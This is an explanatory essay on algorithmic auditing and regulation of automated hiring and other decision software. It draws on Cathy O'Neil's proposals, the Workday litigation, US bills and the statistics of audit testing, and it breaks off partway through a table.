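# Algorithmic auditing as regulation: evidence of safety before release and the case for an AI agency

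## Algorithms that judge people and the audits that test them

An automated decision system is software that scores, ranks or selects people, or that strongly influences decisions about them. Banks use these systems to judge loan applications, insurers to set premiums, courts to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, and employers to sort job applicants. An algorithmic audit is a structured examination of such a system, in a particular use, against stated criteria. An auditor might check, for example, whether hiring software picks out capable applicants and whether it rejects women more often than men. Some critics of automated decisions want the law to require audits. Others want it to go further and forbid the use of a system until its developer has shown that it is accurate and fair.

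### From application to decision

Suppose 400 people apply for an office job, and the recruiter has time to read perhaps 40 applications. The personnel software that the company already rents from an outside vendor has a feature that ranks applicants, so the recruiter switches it on.

*Mobley v. Workday*, a lawsuit in federal court in California, concerns real features of this kind. Workday is a vendor with more than 11,500 client organisations. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), a summary of the company's court filings, lists three features that the plaintiffs challenge. Candidate Skills Match compares a résumé with a job posting, Spotlight measures how well an application fits the opening, and Fetch brings up past applicants.

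In the invented case, the software might pull details such as job titles, dates, degrees and skills from each résumé. It would then compare these with the job posting or, if the vendor trained it on old records, with patterns among the people whom employers hired before. It would score each applicant and rank all 400 by score. The recruiter would read from the top and stop after 40, once she had enough people to interview. The applicant ranked 212th would lose his chance at the job without anyone deciding to reject him or even opening his file.

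The employer wants to know how well each applicant would do the work, but nobody has that information about a person who has not started, so the people who build the model base its score on stand-ins. In *Weapons of Math Destruction*, first published in 2016, the mathematician Cathy O'Neil (2017) gives postcodes and language patterns as typical examples. O'Neil, who built such models herself at a hedge fund and in start-ups, calls models "opinions embedded in mathematics" because people choose the stand-ins and decide what counts as a good employee.

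In hiring, a poor choice can go uncorrected for years because the employer gets little feedback. If Amazon began to recommend lawn-care books to teenage girls, to take O'Neil's example, clicks would plummet and engineers would fix the fault. An employer finds out that some of the people it hired are bad at the job, but never that the applicant in 212th place would have been excellent, because he is working somewhere else.

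### What the applicant can see

The applicant knows only that he applied and heard nothing. O'Neil argued in 2016 that the most worrying systems are at once widespread, secret and damaging. They make important decisions about many people who do not understand how they are scored, and a design mistake hurts whole categories of them. O'Neil grants that human decisions are often bad too, and software differs from a prejudiced manager more in scale than in the damage itself. The manager can shut people out of one firm, but vendors sell the same personality test to every business that will buy it, as O'Neil complained in 99% Invisible's *The Age of the Algorithm*.

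Secrecy then makes the mistake hard to find, and most applicants have no friend inside the company or lawyer in the family to help them find it. In the same interview, O'Neil describes Kyle Behm, a student who had taken time off for treatment of bipolar disorder and then applied for a part-time job at Kroger, a supermarket chain. A personality test from the vendor Kronos "red-lighted" him, which he learned only because a friend worked there. His father, a lawyer, asked what the questions were like. Behm said some resembled those in a mental health assessment he had taken in hospital, and his father sued.

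Knowing the score may not help much either. In 2011 the Washington, D.C. school district fired Sarah Wysocki, a teacher with excellent reviews, along with 205 others. Half of her evaluation came from a statistical model that estimated her contribution to her pupils' progress. Wysocki suspected that the pupils' earlier marks were false. Many had arrived with high reading scores but struggled with simple sentences, and newspapers later found a high level of erasures on tests at 41 schools in the district, including one that had sent her many of her pupils. If somebody had corrected answers on those earlier tests, an honest year of teaching would look like a decline. A district official replied that the erasures were "suggestive" but not conclusive, and that the district had treated her fairly. O'Neil concludes that the people such systems judge must meet a far higher standard of evidence than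 the systems themselves.

These two stories cannot show how often such systems go wrong. O'Neil said in a 2016 interview, *When Algorithms Work Against Us*, that evidence of harm was the hardest thing to find for the book, since people often do not know that anyone has scored them. This shortage is a poor guide to how common the harm is, because secrecy would make evidence scarce either way.

The Workday case shows the same difficulty on a larger scale. More than 15,000 people have joined a claim that the software discriminates by age. Workday answered in November 2026 that there is "no evidence" that its AI features scored the overwhelming majority of them. According to Bot Mutiny, the company also says that applicants describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had enabled a challenged feature and from nearly 500 that had not. The court has not ruled on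 these arguments and will hear them on 9 March 2027. If Workday is right about the applicants' declarations, they are weak evidence of what its software did, though good evidence that an applicant cannot tell from the outside whether software scored him. The filings also fit less well with O'Neil's picture of scale. Workday says that each customer switches on and configures the features for itself, in which case there may be no single system to blame for the outcomes at hundreds of employers.

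Credit scoring shows that such secrecy is a legal choice. The Fair Credit Reporting Act, a US federal law, lets consumers see the data behind their credit scores and correct errors. Another lawsuit, *Kistler v. Eightfold AI*, concerns whether scores for job applicants fall under similar duties. *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law* (Mills, 2026) lists it among the cases now testing the liability of vendors. Sara Collins (2021) argues in *21st Century Snake Oil* that one advantage of human decision makers is that people can ask them for an explanation and challenge a poor one. That is true, but recruiters seldom explain their decisions.

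### What an audit is and who carries it out

Even if the applicant in 212th place had a full right to see his own score, he could not tell from it whether the software marks down older people. He would need to compare all the applicants' scores and ages, which an audit can do.

Writers disagree about what counts as an audit. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (2020) quotes an engineering standard that defines an audit as "an independent evaluation of conformance" to regulations, specifications and similar rules, which must therefore already exist. *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024) uses a broader definition that includes any empirical study comparing a system's performance with the behaviour people expect of it. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) has the strictest definition of the three, requiring formal access to the system and a definite outcome, such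 as pass or fail, that other people can act on. A newspaper investigation of hiring software would count as an audit under the broadest definition but not the strictest.

The more practical difference is who does the examining. The developer's or employer's own staff carry out an internal audit. They can see everything, and they can find a fault before release, when it is cheapest to repair. But *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) reports that outsiders do not regard such audits as credible or independent. Their doubts are understandable. O'Neil observes that insiders tend to find what they expect to find, and may not ask the most probing questions when the answer could cost the company money.

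A company can instead commission an outside firm. The contract gives the auditor access, but it also sets the scope of the audit. A vendor might ask for a check for bias by sex and race but not by age. The auditor's report could then be accurate but of no use to older applicants. For this reason, *A Framework for Assurance Audits* classes work by outside contractors as self-assessment unless there are robust safeguards against conflicts of interest.

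Journalists, academics and campaigners also audit systems uninvited. They choose their own questions, but usually have to treat the system as a black box, studying only its inputs and outputs. To test hiring software, they could submit pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's apparent age and count the replies. Because they would not see the software's scores, they could not easily tell whether the software or the recruiter caused a difference. Companies can also restrict these audits. According to O'Neil, Google has prohibited researchers from creating large numbers of fake profiles to map the biases of its search engine.

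In its broad sense, "third-party auditor" means any auditor who belongs neither to the developer nor to the organisation using the system, even if one of them pays the fee. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) uses the term only for auditors the organisation has not hired, including regulators, and calls hired auditors "external". So when a vendor advertises a third-party audit, it is worth asking who hired the auditor.

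### Before use or after harm

The law can intervene after a product causes harm or before it is used. Under regulation after harm, a vendor may sell any product, but people harmed by it may sue, or a public agency may bring a case. The milder form of regulation before use requires pre-deployment evidence, meaning test results and documents that must exist before release or use. The stricter form is approval regulation, under which nobody may sell or use the product until a regulator permits it.

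Much of the difference is in who has the burden of proof, the duty to produce convincing evidence. The burden matters most when evidence is missing, because the side that has it then loses. For example, to belong to the group in the age claim against Workday, a person must show that the company's AI features "scored, sorted, ranked, or screened" them. Workday says that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data they obtained in the case do not include it. In a lawsuit, that gap hurts the applicants. If the vendor instead had to show, before selling the software, that it treats older applicants fairly, the same gap would keep the software off the market until somebody collected the data.

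Collins, then a lawyer at the advocacy group Public Knowledge, argued that companies should have to demonstrate that their algorithms are safe and effective, because bias is difficult to detect from outside. Collins wanted tests before sale in addition to later enforcement by the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, against sellers who make false claims. Testing before sale seems to need some check afterward. If every employer configures the software differently, a vendor's test cannot establish what will happen to the 400 applicants at one particular company. Someone has to keep measuring after the software is in use, which regulators call post-market monitoring.

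Moving the burden of proof will also keep out some good software for lack of evidence. Meanwhile, the recruiter with 400 applications will go on reading 40 of them, chosen by some other method that nobody has tested either.

### The parts of an audit regime

A law that only required employers to get an audit would achieve little. Effective regulation needs a standard, a measurement, an examiner with access, a duty to act on the result, and a penalty.

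The standard defines what is good enough. In *When Algorithms Work Against Us*, O'Neil complained that "we don't even have a definition of safety for these algorithms", and for hiring software the right definition is not obvious. Perhaps the software should pick people who will do the job well, or select men and women at similar rates. It may do one and not the other, and somebody has to decide how large a shortfall is tolerable.

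O'Neil is mainly concerned with algorithmic decisions about people, while recent US policy deals with frontier models, the general-purpose AI models that are among the most capable available. These need different tests. An auditor of hiring software looks for errors and unequal treatment of applicants, while an examiner of a frontier model looks for dangerous things the model could do or help someone do.

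An auditor measures an actual system against the standard. In 99% Invisible, O'Neil suggests starting by measuring "for whom this fails": who the people are, what harm they suffer, and how the failures are spread across the population. For the invented employer, this would mean finding out how often the software ranks suitable applicants too low to be read, and whether that happens more often to women. Comparing groups requires records of sex, age or race, which the employer may not have.

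The examiner needs the scores, the applicants' data and the settings this employer chose, as well as enough independence to report bad news. *Outsider Oversight* (2022) warns against rushing into AI audits that neglect these needs. It points to third-party audits of companies' environmental and social records, where conflicts of interest have been a problem.

If a well-conducted audit finds that hiring software ranks older applicants lower for no good reason, the employer can still file the report away and keep using the software unchanged unless the law requires it to act. The law could require the employer to repair the software, stop using it or tell the applicants, and it needs to set a deadline.

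Finally, the penalty has to cover employers who never commission an audit as well as those who ignore a bad result. Otherwise, employers who fear a bad result could avoid the penalty by not commissioning an audit. The rules also have to specify who is penalised. In the filings that Bot Mutiny summarises, Workday says it only supplies software and rejected nobody itself. An employer could reply that it relied on the vendor's ranking. Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) reports that a judge ruled in June 2026 that Workday must face claims under California law over its screening software. The company still maintains that recruiters and managers at each employer decide whom to reject, and that a court could only judge its responsibility job by job.

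## The demand for evidence before release, and what such evidence can show

The applicants suing Workday need evidence about decisions that employers have already made, but O'Neil wants companies to produce evidence before they make any decisions. She argued for this in April 2019 in *Yes, Government Should Regulate Automated Decision-Making*, a Bloomberg Opinion column welcoming the Algorithmic Accountability Act, a new bill in Congress. As she described the bill, companies would have to show that new algorithms were "fair and accurate before being allowed to use them", and third-party auditors would carry out the inquiries.

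### O'Neil's proposal

The column supports its argument with failures at companies known for technical skill. Amazon had developed a sexist hiring algorithm, and an IBM facial recognition program worked much less well on black women than on white men. Intellectual property law keeps outsiders from examining most important systems, so O'Neil suspects that many more failures remain undiscovered. Amazon is an awkward example because, as O'Neil notes, the company never used the software, so no new law was needed to protect applicants from it.

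In a 2020 AlgorithmWatch interview, *Lawmakers should provide rule-based descriptions*, she said that her clients tend to have "really good and thoughtful algorithms", while the destructive ones come from companies that would never hire her. If she is right, voluntary audits mostly cover the systems that need them least.

In the same interview O'Neil set out a long-term plan in four steps. First, somebody decides what each existing law means for each kind of algorithm, such as what hiring software must do to comply with the Americans with Disabilities Act of 1990, or what makes insurance pricing non-discriminatory by race. Auditors then build tools that test for compliance. Next, they publish their methods and regularly post the results, so that people can complain about them. Finally, companies may use only algorithms that have passed an audit for compliance with all relevant laws.

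The Americans with Disabilities Act forbids discrimination against disabled applicants, but it contains no formula that a programmer could test an algorithm against. O'Neil wants "an explicit, rule-based description" of what it means for a hiring algorithm not to be racist, and thinks lawmakers can write one. ORCAA's *Explainable Fairness* (2022), a set of slides from her auditing firm, has a rule of this kind for car insurance, under which an insurer has an "unexplained disparity" if outcomes still differ by race after the auditor allows for legitimate factors such as the value of the car.

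The last step makes the plan much stricter than a duty to test. It is close to approval regulation, but O'Neil does not say whether a regulator would review each audit, so in practice the auditor might grant the permission. The ban also applies to the company that uses the software, which usually licenses it from a vendor. The employer with 400 applicants could not use the ranking feature until it passed the audit, and a vendor whose product failed would lose its customers even if no regulator took action against it.

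O'Neil disclosed in the column that she has a financial interest in her plan. She founded ORCAA (O'Neil Risk Consulting and Algorithmic Auditing) in 2016. She told AlgorithmWatch that she had tried to persuade large employers to pay for audits of their hiring software by arguing that they would be liable if something went wrong, but they did not believe her. She wanted legal standards partly "to get this business model to work". Her plan would create customers for her firm. This does not make the plan bad, but her confidence in audits is not independent evidence that they work. In 2020 outsiders had little to check that confidence against, because ORCAA had published documentation for only one audit, of a company called Rentlogic.

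She was later more cautious about what an audit can guarantee. In *The potential for harm when algorithms take over bureaucracies* (2024), an interview with an Argentine journal, she said that "no algorithm is perfect, so it's always going to be unfair to someone", and called for rules for tracking and mitigating harm. She also said that most companies do not want audits because they would rather be able to deny knowing about the harm, so getting an audit has to become cheaper than not getting one.

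In the 2026 SuperDataScience podcast *Weapons of Math Destruction, Ten Years On*, Cathy O'Neil added that before replacing a human process with an algorithm, an organisation should run both in parallel. She said the school districts that scored teachers by statistical model never did this, partly because they could not agree on which older evaluation method was best. After the switch, the organisation should keep measuring everything that could go wrong, as a pilot watches cockpit dials. She would also like companies to report these measurements every quarter and auditors to publish their methods, including their code, even when the results stay private. One reason to publish methods, she said, is that some of her competitors "will just literally write whatever you want to hear for a fee".

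### The bill and its successors

The bill that O'Neil welcomed in 2019 was weaker than she described. Wyden (2019), the Oregon senator who introduced it, told the Senate that it had four main components. The Federal Trade Commission would write regulations requiring companies to conduct impact assessments of highly sensitive algorithms, both new and existing. Companies would examine the algorithms for effects on accuracy, fairness, bias, discrimination, privacy and security, evaluate how well their information systems protected personal data, and correct any problems they found.

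The bill required a company to assess a new high-risk system before putting it into use, but the company could then go ahead without anyone's permission. It had to consult independent auditors and other outside experts only if that was reasonably possible, and could otherwise do the assessment itself. O'Neil noted that companies would have some leeway over whether to publish the results.

Wyden assured the Senate that the bill was "in no way intended to hinder the adoption" of algorithms. Center for Data Innovation's *How to Fix the Algorithmic Accountability Act* (2019) still objected that the definition of a high-risk system was too broad. It urged Congress to study the subject further instead of embracing the precautionary principle, the idea that a technology should not be released until someone has shown it to be safe. The objection to breadth is reasonable, since every system the definition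 covered would have needed an assessment. The charge of precaution fits O'Neil's column better than the bill, which would have delayed a new system only until the company had assessed it. The bill died in committee, according to LegiScan's *US SB1108* (2019), an entry in a database of legislation.

The Algorithmic Accountability Act's sponsors introduced new versions in 2022, 2023 and 2025. The U.S. Senate's *Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2023* (2023) applies mainly to companies that have average annual receipts of more than $50 million or hold data on more than a million people. It also covers much smaller vendors that supply such companies. The U.S. Senate's *Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2025* (2025) imposes the same main duties. A company must send the Federal Trade Commission a summary report before it deploys a new system and every year afterwards. The Commission does not have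 to approve or reply to the report. The text lists independent auditing as one example of how a company might consult people "to the extent possible".

The 2025 Senate bill is far from O'Neil's plan in how it treats missing evidence. A company must evaluate whether its system performs differently by race, sex, age and other characteristics, but only those "for which the covered entity has information". If it has no such data because they are too sensitive to collect, it records that the comparison was infeasible and explains why. A company with a gap like the missing age data in the Workday case could therefore document the gap and start using the software, so the bill would shift the burden of proof very little.

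The duty to act on a bad result is also weak. A company must attempt to eliminate or mitigate a likely serious harm, but the bill provides for cases where it leaves a harm unaddressed and documents why. The public could look up what kinds of measurement a company uses, but not necessarily the results. The Commission would have two years to write the regulations, which would take effect two years after that.

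The timetable has no practical effect for now. LegiScan's *Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2025* (2025) shows no action on the Senate bill since it went to the commerce committee on 25 June 2025. LegiScan shows the House version in the same position since 19 September 2025. All the sponsors are Democrats, and the Senate bill has eight, down from twelve in 2023. Both bills will lapse when this Congress ends in January 2027.

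Yvette Clarke, who sponsors the House version, has also introduced a stricter bill. Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2025* (2025), a developer must first consider whether any expected use of its algorithm could plausibly cause harm. If harm is plausible, the developer must hire an independent auditor to evaluate the algorithm before release. An employer or other organisation that uses the algorithm has a similar duty for its own intended use. Each must then certify that harm is unlikely and that the benefits probably outweigh the harms.

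This bill is the closest Congress has come to what the 2019 column proposed. It would require outside auditors, at least where harm is plausible, and a conclusion as well as a report. Companies would still decide whether harm is plausible enough to need an auditor, and they would sign the certificate themselves. The Commission would receive the evaluation within 30 days of its completion and could punish violations, but it would not license the product. AGORA's *HR 6356 Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2025* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws, dates the proposal to 2 December 2025 and lists it as not enacted.

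### What "harmless" could mean

People who say a company should prove its system harmless may mean any of three standards, and a system can meet one while failing another.

One kind of evidence shows compliance with a defined rule. The law might say, for example, that hiring software must select women at no less than a certain fraction of the rate for men. Two competent auditors with the same data should reach the same answer, and the vendor knows in advance what it has to achieve. But a rule covers only the harms its authors thought of. Software that ranked applicants at random would select men and women at about equal rates but pass over most of the good applicants of both sexes.

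Another standard is that the risk must fall below some threshold. A regulator might require that the software leave unread no more than one in every thousand applications from highly suitable candidates. This standard openly accepts some harm, so someone has to choose the threshold and defend it to the people who are harmed. The auditor also needs a way to estimate the risk, which is harder than checking a rule.

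The remaining standard is that benefits exceed harms. If the software overlooks two highly suitable applicants in a thousand, and a tired recruiter reading the same applications overlooks a hundred, the software fails the threshold of one in a thousand, but switching it off would make matters much worse. A net-benefit test would correctly allow the software. However, such a test can also excuse serious harm to a few people because many others benefit greatly, or harm to applicants because the employer saves more than they lose. The Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act prevents the second problem because it compares only benefits and harms to the individuals whom the algorithm affects, which excludes the employer's savings.

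Under O'Neil's 2020 plan, an algorithm that satisfies every relevant law may be used, whether or not anybody has shown that it does more good than harm. The 2019 column goes further by requiring accuracy as well as fairness. Discrimination law does not set an accuracy standard for hiring software, so the accuracy requirement needs a threshold, which the column does not supply. Her firm, ORCAA, has since moved in that direction. In slides on the California State Assembly's website, it tells auditors to set targets, which may be absolute or relative and may change over time. The parallel run that she recommended in 2026 would provide much of the evidence needed to judge whether an algorithm does more good than harm, but she has not made that judgement a condition of use.

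All three standards depend on measuring the right thing. *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score* (Ragnedda and Ruiu, 2026) describes a commercial algorithm that US health systems used to pick patients for extra care. It predicted each patient's future costs as a stand-in for medical need. Less had historically been spent on black patients than on white patients with comparable illnesses, so black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. Researchers calculated in 2019 that a closer measure of need would have raised the share of black patients among those selected from 17.7% to 46.5%. An auditor who checked only how well the algorithm predicted costs could have passed it.

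### What a clean test proves

If the standard is settled, the measurement is right, and an auditor tests the system and finds no errors, how much has the vendor proved?

An auditor can recognise some errors in a single case, such as when background-check software attributes somebody else's criminal record to an applicant. If such an error has an unknown probability p in each case, and the auditor runs n independent cases, then each case is free of the error with probability 1 − p, and all n are free of it with probability (1 − p)^n.

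With few cases, a clean result means little. If the software makes the error 1% of the time, 100 cases will still come out clean with a probability of 0.99^100, or about 37%. To find out which error rates a clean test does rule out, statisticians look for the value of p at which a clean run would be a surprise. By convention, a surprise is something with a probability of 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p. So −np ≈ −3, and

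p ≈ 3/n

This is the 95% upper bound on the error rate after n clean cases. If the true rate were higher, the chance of a clean run would be less than 5%. The true rate could also be far below the bound, or zero, and the test cannot distinguish between these possibilities.

After 3,000 trials without an error, the upper bound on the error rate is 3/3,000, or 0.1%. At that rate, a system that goes on to make 10 million decisions would make 10,000 errors, even though it made none in testing. To lower the bound to ten errors in 10 million decisions, the auditor would need 3 million trials without an error.

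The errors may also fall unevenly. If 5% of the people in the test belong to a minority, only 150 of the 3,000 trials concern them, and the bound for that group is 3/150, or 2%. The group would receive 500,000 of the 10 million decisions, so a 2% error rate would mean 10,000 errors. All the errors that the test failed to rule out could therefore fall on this group. An auditor who wants the same 0.1% bound for the minority needs 3,000 trials from that group alone.

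The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent. An auditor could reach 3,000 trials by taking 300 real applications and making ten versions of each with trivial changes in wording. If the software treats all ten versions of each application alike, the test contains only 300 independent trials, and the bound is 1% instead of 0.1%.

Discrimination is harder to test for than this kind of error. It usually shows only in a comparison between groups, so "no failures in 3,000 trials" has no clear meaning. The 3/n bound therefore applies to something like a best case, in which everybody can agree on what counts as a failure.

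### After the software goes into use

Even this bound holds only while the cases in use resemble the cases in the test. Suppose that a tenth of the people the system later judges belong to a group the auditor never tested, such as applicants with foreign qualifications. The 3,000 trials provide no information about them. If the system got every one of them wrong, the overall error rate would be about 10%, a hundred times the bound. Someone who knows the software may have good reason to dismiss this extreme case, but the error-free test result is not a reason to do so.

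A system can also be put to a different use. In the 2024 interview, O'Neil compares two uses of facial recognition. When an office uses it at the door, a person it fails to recognise has to talk to a security guard. When the police use it on stills from a robbery video, a person it wrongly matches may spend two weeks in jail. The images may be worse in the second use, which would raise the error rate, and each error does far more damage. O'Neil concludes that nobody can audit facial recognition as such, only a particular use of it.

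The Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act restricts "off-label use," a phrase borrowed from medicine. A developer may not knowingly sell an algorithm for a type of decision that the evaluation did not cover, and a user may not knowingly apply it to such a decision without taking on the developer's duties. The rule would stop a vendor from selling a tested hiring tool as a parole tool. It might not stop an employer from using software tested on office jobs to fill warehouse jobs, since both decisions are about hiring.

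Updates raise the same problem because, strictly speaking, a new version of the software is a new system that has not been through trials. Repeating the trials after every correction to a menu would be excessive, but retraining a model on fresh data may change any applicant's score. The Act requires a fresh evaluation for a "material change" and lets the company limit it to the harm that the change might cause. This is a sensible compromise, but the company is the first to judge which changes are material, and a vendor that updates its model every month could judge in its own favour twelve times a year.

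Somebody therefore has to keep checking after release. In SAP's *Unmasking unconscious bias in AI*, O'Neil advises businesses not to deploy an algorithm without evidence that it works, and then to test whether it looks fair in real life. Her example is a company that wants more women in management. If women made up half the applicants before the company introduced the algorithm and a quarter afterwards, something may be wrong. This comparison takes almost no work, but it can't be made before release because it depends on how real people respond to the system.

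Both bills in Congress provide for such checks. The 2025 Senate bill would require companies to compare performance in tests with performance in use, or explain why they could not. The Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act would require organisations that use an algorithm to assess it every year. When an auditor has to investigate harm, the developer would receive a summary of the findings. A vendor with several hundred customers could then learn that its software works well for most of them but badly for the few that chose unusual settings.

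The same arithmetic applies to monitoring as to testing. If a system makes errors in 0.1% of decisions, an employer that reviews 3,000 randomly chosen decisions has a 95% chance of finding at least one error. If it reviews only 100, it will probably find none. The sample also has to include rejected applicants, so the employer would have to pull some low-ranked applications at random and have somebody read them. Monitoring also finds an error only after it has happened to someone, which is the reason to test before release.

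### Why an imperfect test may be worth requiring

Collins claims that putting the burden of proof on companies would greatly reduce the likelihood of biased algorithms reaching the public. This is a smaller claim than saying companies can prove their algorithms will do no harm. If 3,000 flawless trials leave room for 10,000 errors, nobody can provide such proof, and a critic could fairly object to a law that required it.

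The formula supports her. A bad system that makes errors 1% of the time would make 100,000 of them in 10 million decisions. Its chance of getting through 3,000 trials without an error is 0.99^3,000, which is less than one in a trillion. Even a test of 300 trials would catch it about 95% of the time. So if the trials resemble real use, a test can keep out a bad system almost every time even though it cannot certify a good one as perfect, and that may be most of what matters to a regulator.

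One drawback is that people may trust a system more than they should because it has passed an audit. The summary of a podcast by Frazier and O'Neil (2026), *Let's Do the Science! Talking Algorithms with Cathy O'Neill*, warns that an audit can create "a false sense of security". The Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act tries to address this by making companies publish a notice that the audit "does not guarantee that this algorithm is safe". The notice is accurate, but probably few job applicants would read it.

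A strict test also rejects good systems. Software that makes three errors in every 10,000 decisions has about a 59% chance of making at least one in 3,000 trials, so it would probably fail a test that allows none. Suppose the human staff it would have replaced make errors in 1% of decisions. The employer would then have to keep a process that makes about thirty times as many errors, because nobody required the staff to take the test. O'Neil's parallel run avoids this by putting the staff through the same trials as the software.

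## How an algorithmic audit is designed and calculated

Before an employer can test its software and its staff in the same way, somebody has to decide what counts as failing. O'Neil's firm, ORCAA, starts an audit by discussing this and does the statistics later. The auditor picks one use of an algorithm, identifies whom it could harm, chooses measurements and limits, and investigates when a measurement crosses a limit. After any repair, somebody keeps monitoring the same measurements. The calculations are mostly simple, and they often affect the result less than earlier choices do, such as which outcome to compare and which differences between people to adjust for.

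### Finding out who could be hurt

The auditor first establishes who will use the algorithm, on whom, and for what decision. O'Neil's comparison of facial recognition at an office door and in a police investigation shows why. The software could be identical in both places, but the auditor would count how often it fails to recognise an employee at the door and how often it matches an innocent person to a suspect in the investigation.

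*Auditing as Policy* (O'Neil, 2023), a note to the OECD's competition committee, uses a type 2 diabetes risk score as another example. A doctor can use the score to keep a patient well, but an employer can use it as a pretext for rejecting a job applicant. A more accurate score would help the patient and hurt the applicant, so an auditor who knew only its accuracy could not tell whether it was safe.

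For the chosen use, ORCAA draws up an ethical matrix, adapted from the work of the bioethicist Ben Mepham. It has a row for each group of people with a stake in the algorithm and a column for each concern. As O'Neil and her colleagues describe in *Auditing Algorithmic Risk*, published in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, they ask representatives of each group, in plain language, how the system could fail or benefit them. They then judge each risk by how likely it is, how many people it would harm, and how badly. A red cell means somebody could suffer grave harm or the algorithm breaks a hard constraint such as a law. Yellow means some ethical worry, and green means the group gets what it wants.

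A matrix for hiring software might look like this invented one:

| | Suitable applicants rank too low | Women score below equally qualified men | Recruiters read fewer applications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women who apply | Red | Red | – |
| Men who apply | Red | – | – |
| Employer | Yellow | Red | Green |
| Vendor | Yellow | Yellow | Green |

The employer and the vendor get all the green cells. An employer that tested the software for its own benefit alone would measure only the time saved.

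The article applies the matrix to Tessa, a chatbot on the website of the National Eating Disorders Association, a US charity. The charity meant Tessa to replace a helpline run by paid staff, but took it down in May 2023 after users posted screenshots of harmful diet advice. Bad advice to a visitor with an eating disorder is a red cell in the matrix, so an auditor would have tried to provoke such advice before release. The authors conclude that an audit could have prevented the failure. That is plausible, but they drew up the matrix after learning what had gone wrong, and they imagined the stakeholders' concerns instead of interviewing anyone. The evidence would be stronger if auditors completed matrices before release and those matrices predicted later failures.

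The matrix also works only for fairly narrow uses. O'Neil accepts that nobody can comprehensively audit something as broad as ChatGPT or Facebook's news feed. She would instead consider one serious harm to one group at a time, such as eating disorders among teenagers who use social media.

### Turning a concern into a number

An audit might examine whether hiring software scores women below equally qualified men. In O'Neil's example for the OECD, the software gives each candidate a "fit score" from 1 to 100 and sorts the candidates into low, medium and high tiers. Managers then choose whom to interview. An auditor could compare men's and women's average scores, their shares of each tier, or their chances of an interview.

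These comparisons can give very different impressions. Suppose that scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points, and that men average 2.8 points more than women. That gap looks small on a scale of 100, but if 30% of men score high enough for the high tier, only about 21% of women will. The gap in interviews might be larger or smaller, because interviews also depend on the managers' choices.

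Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply, the software puts 300 of the men and 210 of the women in the high tier, and the employer interviews everyone in that tier and nobody else. The impact ratio, the measure at the centre of New York City's audit law for hiring software, is one group's selection rate divided by that of the group selected most often:

0.21 / 0.30 = 0.70

Under the four-fifths guideline, a rule of thumb from US employment regulators, a ratio below 0.80 is a warning sign. To reach 0.80, the software would have had to select 240 women, 30 more than it did.

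The ratio can mislead when nearly everyone passes. If an employer's background check passes 99% of men and 90% of women, the ratio is 0.91, well above the threshold, although women fail ten times as often. The ratio is also unstable when the numbers are small. If three of ten men and two of ten women get interviews, it is 0.67, and interviewing one more woman would raise it to 1.00.

To find out whether chance could explain a gap, the auditor can use a two-proportion test. She first works out the selection rate for everyone together, which is 510 out of 2,000, or 0.255. If men and women really had the same chance of selection, the difference between their rates would still vary from one batch of applicants to the next, with a standard error of

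√(0.255 × 0.745 × (1/1,000 + 1/1,000)) ≈ 0.0195

The observed difference is 0.09, so

z = 0.09 / 0.0195 ≈ 4.6

By convention, a difference is statistically significant if z is above 1.96 or below −1.96. Chance alone would produce a value that extreme 5% of the time, and a value as extreme as 4.6 about four times in a million.

If only 100 men and 100 women apply, and the software selects 30 of the men and 21 of the women, the impact ratio is still 0.70, but the standard error rises to about 0.062 and z falls to about 1.5. Chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 14% of the time, so the result is not significant. The women are no better off than before, but the smaller sample gives the auditor less evidence of a disparity.

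An employer could easily present such a result as evidence that the software doesn't discriminate. If the software's true selection rates are 30% and 21%, an audit with 100 people in each group will miss the disparity about seven times out of ten. The auditor needs roughly 370 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting it. As with the 3/n bound on error rates, the smallest groups get the least protection, and a small employer may never have enough applicants to test for disparities affecting them.

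With very large numbers of applicants, even a small difference can be statistically significant. If the software selects 30% of 100,000 men and 29.5% of 100,000 women, z is about 2.4, which is significant, but the impact ratio is 0.98 and few people would call the difference serious. A draft rule for life insurers in Colorado, which ORCAA helped to develop, deals with this by using two limits. O'Neil and her co-authors explain that an insurer must investigate if denial rates differ between races by a statistically significant amount and by more than five percentage points. If hiring software had to meet these limits, the nine-point gap would require an investigation with 2,000 applicants but not with 200.

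A regulator could also set a relative limit, for example by requiring action from every company whose gap is above the industry's median. Such a limit tightens as companies improve, but half the industry always passes, even if every company's gap is large.

The four-fifths guideline may soon lose its official backing. It comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) and other federal bodies adopted in 1978. Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), an opinion from the US Justice Department, concludes that the guidelines are unconstitutional because they pressure employers to make decisions by race. According to the National Law Review, the EEOC's agenda projected a final rule in November 2026 that would withdraw its interpretive guidelines, effective January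 2027. Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026), a law firm briefing, points out that the opinion lacks the force of law and that employers can still be liable for practices with unequal effects. Auditors can calculate the ratio even if the guidelines are withdrawn, but fewer employers may want the result.

### Deciding what explains the gap

A ratio of 0.70 means that the software selects women less often, but not necessarily that it treats equally qualified women worse. *Explainable Fairness in Regulatory Algorithmic Auditing* (O'Neil, Sargeant and Appel, 2024) calls ORCAA's method for distinguishing the two "explainable fairness". The auditor measures the outcome for each group and, if the groups differ, looks for a legitimate factor that could explain the difference. She then measures again among people who are alike in that factor. If a large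 gap remains and nobody can offer another valid factor, she concludes that the system is unfair.

In the hiring example, the employer might say that the men had more experience. Suppose the auditor divides the 2,000 applicants accordingly and finds this:

| | Men who applied | Men selected | Women who applied | Women selected |
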